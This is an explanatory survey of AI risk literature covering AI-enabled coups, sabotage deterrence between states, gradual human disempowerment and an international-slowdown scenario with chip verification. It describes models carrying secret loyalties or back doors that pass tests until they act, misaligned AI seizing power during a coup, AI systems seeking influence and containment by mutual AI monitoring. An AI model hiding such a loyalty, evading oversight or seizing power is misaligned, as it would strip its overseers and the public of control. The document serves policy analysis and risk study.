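Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Most directly, military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. A general who now needs thousands of soldiers to occupy a capital could send drones instead. AI could also replace prosecutors, tax inspectors and censors.

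The more accomplices a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or inform the police. Suppose it needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With three people it is about 86%. Real plotters don't decide independently. One public refusal can encourage others, which makes a large conspiracy even more fragile once someone objects.

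Secret loyalty is harder to detect because the system works normally for its official users while covertly serving someone else. The head of an AI company could build such a loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and seize power after the army had deployed them. As with a patient misaligned AI, tests can miss the danger because the system behaves well until it has a chance to act. If a secretly loyal model also did the company's AI research, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence, and notes that an engineer or an outside hacker could plant the necessary back door.

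The remaining danger is that a few insiders might have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to build up power until they were ready for a coup. Nobody has shown that the models companies now keep for internal use are capable enough to make this possible.

### Company leaders and heads of government

A company's leaders would start with the best AI but no army and no legal authority. Their most plausible route is to sell AI systems that are secretly loyal to them to the armed forces, ministries and other companies, then wait until those systems run enough of the country for the leaders to take power. They would have to keep the secret for years from their own staff and from a government that could seize the company.

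A head of government already has the police, the army and legal authority, and lacks only people who will obey an unlawful order. He or she could automate the state openly, as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. This might not look like a coup until the leader cancels an election or ignores a court. What happens then depends on how developers have trained the AI systems. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold a constitution, and some would keep that oath, but a drone trained only to follow the chain of command would carry out the order. A procurement document written years earlier, with no coup in mind, could therefore determine the outcome.

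The two could also work together, since the company needs legal protection and the politician needs the model.

Competition between laboratories is the best protection against a company's leaders seizing power. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties have AI almost as good as the plotters', they have a fair chance of exposing the plot. A fast takeoff would weaken this protection because each month of lead would give a larger advantage. Competition protects much less against a head of government, who can force companies to hand over their computing power, as the President does in *AI 2027*. Citizens with a good AI model would also still lack military weapons such as tanks.

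Employees can also refuse to help, but their refusal only matters while the project needs them. To build a secret loyalty into a model today, a chief executive would probably need help from engineers with access to its training, and their colleagues might notice odd changes to the code or data. Once AI does most of the research, the chief executive could ask the AI to make the changes instead.

Another objection is that software can't occupy a parliament. A company building its own robot army would need factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. But a coup takes far less force than a foreign conquest, and most of that force already exists. Plotters who controlled the army's drones and communications might only need to hold a few buildings and keep other units confused for a few days. The risk therefore depends more on how far a country has automated its armed forces than on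 how many robots its factories can produce. A country whose army is still mostly human keeps the check that stopped the coup in Moscow.

The plotters also have to trust their AI. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters couldn't easily use people to supervise it during the coup. If the AI did hand over the power, the commenter adds, that would at least suggest that alignment was working. The risk of losing power to the AI should deter a careful plotter, but it may not deter someone who is about to lose office or go to prison.

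### From a research lead to military supremacy

A government could also leave its own institutions intact and use AI to dominate other countries. Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to do this the dominance doctrine. They draw on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among other works. The doctrine assumes that the developers can control what they build. Its argument has four steps:

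1. AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion.
2. The leading country has the best AI and therefore makes the fastest progress. Even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Automated factories produce them in large numbers.
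4. The leader disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes. No one is then left to challenge it.

If two countries follow the same accelerating path a few months apart, the gap in their capabilities widens while progress accelerates but closes when progress levels off. To use its lead, the country ahead therefore has to turn its research into finished weapons before its rival reaches the same plateau. An AI might design a missile shield in days, but building and testing it would take much longer.

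Nuclear weapons make the fourth step especially hard. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable all its missiles would probably miss some. Disabling 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads, enough to destroy many cities. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to win, from an "overwhelming" one, which would also let it win with negligible losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might still prefer to trade.

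The leader might not keep its lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought China was about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Stolen weights would help less if China lacked the chips to run as many copies as the United States.

Supporters of the doctrine mostly want a coalition of democracies to win and then press other countries to give up dangerous AI, perhaps in return for a share of the benefits. Many see China as a serious contender, so they argue that the democracies must try to win the race but don't predict that they will. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a democracy would survive its own victory, because the group in charge of the AI would no longer have to fear voters or courts. A national project built to beat China would put the strongest AI in very few hands, creating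 the conditions for a coup at home.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would act long before anyone could disarm them. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would want to stop it, because the rival might keep control of the AI and dominate everyone, or lose control and endanger everyone. The state could hack the project or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none can safely try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

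Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each.

| Claim | Reasons for | Reasons against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | It watches American AI closely, and a misaligned system would be as bad for it as an obedient one | Nuclear weapons may still protect it, and many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence | 70% |
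| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | It can't rely on American promises that nobody could enforce later | It fears retaliation and may hope to catch up instead | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | Americans care more about avoiding a world war than about supremacy | Work could continue in fortified or scattered data centres, and backing down might look weak | 60% |

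Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. By Delaney's definitions, the first two claims give a 42% chance that attacks delay the American project by six months, whether or not the United States then gives in. The lead may be only a few months, so a six-month delay could wipe it out without deterring anyone.

### Whether rivals would see the threshold

Sabotage has to come before the leader becomes too strong to stop. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without people. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave time to respond. They add that the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that most AI companies have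 security poor enough for a capable state to find out what they are doing.

However, a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to do research. In a software explosion there might be nothing new to photograph, and a foreign government would then depend on spies inside the company. Even outsiders a company has invited in struggle to judge the pace of progress, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

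A country could also approach the line gradually. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, since no single step seems worth a war. A country that enlarged its training runs by 10% a month, for example, would triple them within a year. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Ord's argument about generation times makes such a short interval less likely, but a government might need months just to agree on what its spies had found.

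Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have said that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because a country gains little from blacking out another in peacetime and so has no reason to go near the line. With AI, each step towards the line brings profits and perhaps supremacy, so the leader has a strong reason to keep testing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that the proposal needs changes to meet these conditions.

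Rivals would probably notice that something important was under way but not know how close it was to success. That uncertainty could lead them to wait too long or to attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

### Whether the leader would believe the threat

The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

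China could make its threats more credible by starting with a minor attack, which would also leave time to negotiate before a larger one. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking training runs to paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables, killing leading researchers, launching missile strikes, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the country.

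Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too heavily on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, so the victim of an attack must know who attacked and still have weapons left. Sabotage instead prevents the danger, and a ruined training run is a setback even if nobody knows who ruined it. They are right that anonymous sabotage can cause delay, but it is much worse at producing an agreement, because a government that doesn't know who attacked it also doesn't know whose demands to meet.

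The deeper problem, according to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supremacy is worth 100 and a lost project 0. Even a 10% chance of evading sabotage makes the attempt worth 10, which is better than stopping. If the attempt also carries a 5% chance of a war valued at −1,000, its expected value falls to 10 − 50 = −40, and stopping is better. In this example the leading country stops only because it fears war, but the same fear also restrains the saboteur.

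In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to continue. That country would have to spend money on fortifications instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This claim is weaker than the claim that the threat of sabotage would deter the country, but it is more believable. Covert attacks that slow the leader down seem quite likely, but a stable peace based on the threat of missile strikes seems much less likely, particularly if the saboteur keeps racing ahead itself.

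Delaney argues that whether such a standoff would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how a person values a future shared with China compared with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept a lot of risk to get one.

### What safeguards could prevent

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and monitor those systems. This would stop a president or chief executive who had only ordinary access. It wouldn't stop someone who could retrain the model or use a copy without the restrictions, so the company would also have to prevent anyone from changing a model alone.

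They also want companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Auditors who can inspect the training data and the record of changes should catch clumsy tampering. But they could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in a situation they never test, and if they rely on the company's own AI for help, that AI may share the loyalty.

Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's products would affect only part of the army. This would not protect against a head of government whom all the systems are designed to obey. To guard against such a leader, legislators would have to define in law which orders military AI must refuse, and do so while they could still enforce it.

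Sharing the most capable models with legislatures, courts and outside experts would end exclusive access, but every additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists who could use it to make viruses, so they would also have to limit access to it. Giving access to a few dozen accountable institutions is a reasonable compromise, though it depends on those institutions staying independent of one another.

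None of these measures would keep one state from dominating the rest. Delaney suggests the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. American leaders may not want to limit themselves this much, and China would need a way to check that they had.

Deterrence also conflicts with protection against coups. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for those who favour deterrence. The aim is to let rivals see what a project is doing and disable it without bombs. This weaker security would also let an intruder steal the model or plant a secret loyalty in it. Rival states could avoid much of this problem if they could agree to admit inspectors who can check how a company uses its chips but can't touch its models.

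## Gradual loss of human control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without anyone trying to take it from them. Companies, governments and individuals would hand AI one task after another because it did them better or more cheaply. This process requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor an AI that seeks power.

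People have some deliberate control over economies, states and cultures through voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people as well as they do mainly because they have always needed people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas. A government that starved its workers would lose its revenue. If AI did the work, the government would no longer have this reason to feed them. People would be disempowered once they were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent and might end in extinction, because people need land and energy that an automated economy could put to other uses.

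### Christiano's and Critch's failure stories

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described an early version of this scenario. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. It can find the message most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants. AI would widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies. Police forces that use AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. Investors might try to improve the world with their profits, while their advisers merely convinced them that they were succeeding.

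People could correct such measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated to make without AI. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves, and a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Christiano presents both halves as what might happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want. He makes a similar assumption in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), where society handles AI more competently than he expects but the outcome is still worse than he expects.

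In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why it could be hard to reverse course. Once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from trying.

Andrew Critch put more emphasis on the pressures on everyone who uses AI. In the "Production Web", a story from his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt AI management software because those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Their former employees receive generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they already depend on the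 companies for basic needs. The machines eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating to keep up with the companies. Each version ends the same way because competition drives it, no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Stopping a single company would likewise do little, and changing the rules for all of them might be easier.

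The ending is the least convincing part. People would notice a shortage of drinking water long before it killed them. Critch says governments don't act because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relied on them.

### The economy, the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has accounted for about 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the two are connected. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for people who can pay, and most people can pay because they have useful work. Earlier machines replaced people only in narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. AI could do both, and companies can copy it without training new workers or paying payroll taxes. Even the expectation of automation discourages people from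 training, since few students will spend six years preparing for a job that AI may do in five.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they direct 90% of the world's wealth, and AI systems direct the other 10% with no real supervision. If the human part grows by 5% a year and the AI part by 15%, the two will be equal after about 24 years. People's wealth will have more than tripled by then, but their share will have fallen to half. After another 24 years it will be a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even if entertainment is almost free.

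States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. This is a danger, not a certainty. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most of its adults still work and pay tax. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order. A government might automate policing without planning a coup, because it may be the cheapest way to reduce crime. If AI drafts and interprets laws, they could become too complex for citizens to use without AI.

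The argument about culture draws on evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear too. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, an idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes from August 2025, calls this argument one of the paper's best points.

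A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survives partly because models can easily reproduce it. Culture is also the hardest of the three systems to assess, because it shapes the preferences people would use to judge whether it was serving them.

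### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, so correction is possible even against a rich industry. It would be harder if the industry provided most of the government's revenue and much of the information that voters received.

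Trying to repair one system can also put more strain on another. If AI replaces most workers, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. A government that protected its citizens from AI propaganda would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would make it more important to protect them from manipulation.

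### An insurer, its regulator and its voters

A hypothetical home insurer operates in an American state where voters elect the insurance commissioner. It spends $95 for every $100 it collects. Its rivals start using AI to assess claims, which cuts their costs to $85 and lets them charge $90. If the insurer matched that price but kept its human assessors, it would lose $5 where it used to earn $5. So it automates too, and its customers are pleased to be paid in a day instead of a month.

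At first, managers review the AI's decisions and overrule 5% of them. An audit finds that the AI was right in most of those cases, so the board ends the reviews. Over the next few years AI also takes over pricing, investment and negotiations with builders.

The commissioner has 40 examiners, who used to check each insurer's prices once a year. Insurers now change their prices daily and submit thousands of pages to justify them. The legislature won't pay for hundreds of new examiners, so the commissioner buys an AI system that reads everything and catches more overcharging than the examiners did. When examiners retire, nobody replaces them.

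Voters used to hear about the commissioner from local newspapers and angry neighbours, but now they ask their AI assistants, which correctly report that prices have fallen and complaints are rare. Most people follow the assistants' advice on how to vote because it has been good in the past and they find insurance boring.

Everyone judges the system by prices, speed and the number of complaints. The insurers' AI systems improve all three by refusing to cover older neighbourhoods, where claims are complicated. Buyers can't get a mortgage on an uninsured house, so house prices there collapse and people gradually leave. The regulator's figures don't show this because they count only complaints from policyholders.

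Eventually the residents campaign for a commissioner who promises to bring back human review, and she wins. She has full legal authority but only three examiners, none of whom understands the pricing models. Approvals take months, insurers stop selling policies and house sales stall across the state. The voters who elected her want the automated system back, and she gives in. The insurer's directors can't do much either, because if they alone covered the old neighbourhoods at a loss, they would have to charge other customers more and would lose them to rivals.

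Nobody seized power, and every decision to delegate solved a real problem. People still own the company and elect the commissioner, but they can no longer do the work themselves, so they can't refuse the results. One state could recover by hiring experts from elsewhere or copying another state's rules. The loss would become permanent only if something similar happened in most important institutions at about the same time, leaving few experts to hire and no better system to copy.

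### Why aligned AI may not prevent it

The AI systems in this example do what their users ask. The company's AI earns profits within the law, the regulator's AI catches overcharging, and the assistants answer questions accurately. An honest AI could tell the company's directors that automation across the industry was weakening public control, but it would also have to tell them that a company that held back alone would go bankrupt. The directors would probably believe both and automate. Aligning each AI with its user doesn't resolve conflicts between users or protect people whom no user asked an AI to consider.

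A good objection is that it is unclear when a fully automated company that still obeys its shareholders would use resources against their wishes. The companies in the Production Web pursue opaque goals that they picked up in training, so Critch's story partly depends on misaligned AI. If the AI were aligned, the owners could tell their companies to stop. But they may have little reason to, because each company's owners receive the full profit from automation and bear only a small part of the loss of public control. People who don't own any companies would not have this power to stop them.

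The owners could still agree to hold back, and AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and check. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI will improve cooperation before competition removes people from the important decisions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post in Zvi's newsletter, treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

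Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent a gradual loss of control. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

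### Property, votes and good advice

Without jobs, people would still have property and votes. Amadori and colleagues describe a family of views they call the replacement doctrine, in which people remain part of the economy, even if only as consumers and owners of capital. If AI made the economy ten times larger, someone with a modest pension fund could live very well. Voters could also share the gains with people who own nothing. Democracies already pay pensions to retired people, who do little paid work, partly because so many of them vote.

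Owning something gives a person influence only if they can direct how it is used, which Christiano's badly advised investors can't. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many stayed rich, so the example is better evidence for a loss of influence than for ruin. Pensioners are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they have working children, today's workers expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. Votes offer better protection than property because everyone has one, but voters must be able to tell what their government is doing, and officials must be able to carry out voters' instructions.

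Good AI advisers might solve the first of these problems. An assistant that cared about a voter's long-term interests would mention the abandoned neighbourhoods without being asked, and could suggest keeping enough trained examiners to run the system by hand. This is a strong objection to any story in which people lose control because they don't notice what is happening.

Advice can't help, however, if institutions act on it too slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even with superintelligent advisers, decisions would still have to wait for people to think and for official schedules. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, it would be as if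 people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This objection is much weaker if change is gradual, and advisers would then have more time to be heard.

### Conflict and backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would accept such a decline quietly. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

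Jedlička expects society to divide. People whose income depends on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost their jobs or independence could form a resistance movement. Personal relationships might deepen the split, because some people would become attached to AI companions and others would resent being watched and guided by machines. He also thinks countries are more likely to follow different paths than to share a single worldwide decline, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over AI companies.

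His term "social singularity" refers to a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, possibly before it exists. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. A prediction about AI could also prevent what it predicts. If enough people believed they were about to lose control, they might stop the development that would have caused the loss.

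Public opposition might not prevent a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and policing could stop a protest before it grew. Christiano expects public anger to be poorly directed and thinks countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. But a country that fell behind could still keep people in charge of its own institutions unless a stronger one forced it to change.

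Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but humans could also lose control through a decline with riots and reversals. The Luddites, for example, failed to stop the power loom. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. The timing of a backlash would matter a great deal, because a strike works when an employer needs the strikers, and a government is reluctant to anger people who pay its taxes and serve in its army. Resistance would have its best chance while AI was still replacing people, but many of them would still be benefiting from AI at that point.

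### What the data of 2025 and 2026 can show

The best direct evidence on delegation concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that involved their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Others treated the AI as an authority over them. Among conversations with user feedback, the share that could disempower someone rose over time, but the cause is uncertain. Users may have come to rely on AI more, or different people may have started using it or leaving feedback. The study also measures the situation of individuals, including whether their beliefs are accurate, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions still respond to people.

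Companies are delegating to AI too, as Anthropic's growing use of it in its own research shows, but delegation doesn't always mean losing control. An airline passenger can't fly the plane but still chooses the destination. Similarly, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

Labour statistics are also hard to interpret. A fall in hiring for jobs that AI can do would show that companies were replacing some workers, but those workers might find other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Rising wages wouldn't refute the argument either, because they are compatible with both lasting prosperity and the early stage of disempowerment. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while people still do some of the work, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.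 A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be more informative, though people could replace the lost wages with income from assets they own or government payments.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how complex new laws are. They acknowledge that nobody knows where useful assistance ends and harmful replacement begins, or when the loss of influence becomes critical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same problem in the narrower field of military AI, where researchers still need a formal definition before they can look for warning signs in data collected over many years.

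The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is the hardest to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate scores for how much influence people have and how likely they are to lose it for good. Surveys and economic statistics could help estimate the first, but they are of little use for the second. Testing whether institutions can take decisions back from AI would be more useful. A regulator could switch off its AI for a month each year and record how many cases its staff completed and how many mistakes they made. If the results got worse every year, the regulator would be losing its ability to manage without AI, even if its performance with AI kept improving.

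## AI 2040: superintelligence delayed by an international agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, extinction or rule by a small committee. In its *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, governments avoid both. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Lead author Thomas Larsen and five co-authors recommend policies and then predict what would follow if governments adopted them. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

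According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the group's members put the chance that misaligned AI kills all humanity at 10–30%. If alignment succeeded, a few people, or even one, could control the world's only army of superintelligences.

The group doesn't expect companies to slow down enough on their own. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how big a lead the first company to automate its research would have, and how much of it the company would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead. That would leave one extra month for safety work, but Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. He says so in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

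### The path to 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes international cooperation. China accepts because its leaders fear unemployment, rogue AI and what an American superintelligence might do to them. China is also behind in AI, so an agreement that kept the two countries level would improve its position.

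The first year's rules are crude so that inspectors can check them easily. Companies declare their chips, and all new training stops while existing models keep serving customers. Most other countries then join, and the members form a body called the Consortium. In 2030 research starts again under four principles:

- Buy time: governments slow progress whenever they aren't confident that it is safe.
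- Total research transparency: companies publish almost all their research, including how they train each model. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Broad diffusion: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Reversibility: progress comes mainly from bigger data centres, which governments can switch off, rather than from better algorithms, which nobody can recall once they are public.

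The United States and China then let AI improve only up to a limit that they raise together. In 2035 they pause at systems that match top human experts in every field. Nobody can fully trust these systems yet, so safety depends on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies monitor one another, and people constantly test the defences by trying to break them. Alexander accepts that these measures couldn't contain a superintelligence, which is why the Consortium doesn't build one yet.

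The expert-level systems spend the next few years on alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. If the AIs failed, the pause could continue. In the story they succeed just in time, and in 2040 regulators gradually let AI advance to superintelligence. By then institutions have handed so much over to AI that people couldn't shut it down even if they wanted to.

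### Growth, jobs and shares of compute

The economy grows quickly even while superintelligence is delayed. Expert-level AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Real output grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with the usual 3% or so in the United States. The Consortium's members later limit growth to one doubling a year, partly because unequal growth could start an arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

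The share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, according to Hamamoto, who used the October version. The figure in the July interview was 8% for 2036–37. Fees on permits for computing power and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend", which gives every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which AI 2040 calls a concession to political reality. The United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Most of that 45% goes to nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or chip factories.

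James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a year. He notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. AI 2040 acknowledges that its exact figures are uncertain. Inspectors could still count chips if growth were much slower, but the politics would be harder, because the dividend reconciles voters to losing their jobs.

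### Counting the chips

Verification focuses on hardware because software can cross a border in seconds, while training a leading model requires vast numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make these chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. About 99% of the world's AI compute is in large data centres, which are hard to hide.

The scenario measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has to account for its holdings. About 1% of past sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced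 chips, and governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres and install devices that detect new training. Eventually all AI chips go to licensed sites that both countries audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, a small amount compared with what companies already spend.

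Some uses of AI would be much harder to check than training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political barriers. The Consortium might therefore know exactly how each country trained its models but have little idea which of those models controlled the country's drones.

### Where cheating would be easiest

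A covert project would need chips and algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The declaration threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so 0.5% would be 1.4 million. The AI Futures Project calculates that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

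By 2034, however, the scenario's world total is 60 billion H100-equivalents. A covert project with 0.5% of that would have 300 million, more than the whole world had five years earlier. Inspectors would have to become about 200 times more precise to rule out a covert project of the same absolute size.

Algorithms are harder to control than chips because a researcher can memorize one. Under total research transparency, a covert project could also read about most of them. The co-author assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, whose results are stored in a model's weights. If 67% of the first half leaks and 10% of the second, a covert project can use 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%, of all progress. Secrecy would reduce the leak but also hide information that regulators and outside experts need.

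| Policy | Progress that covert projects can use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see everything and release filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

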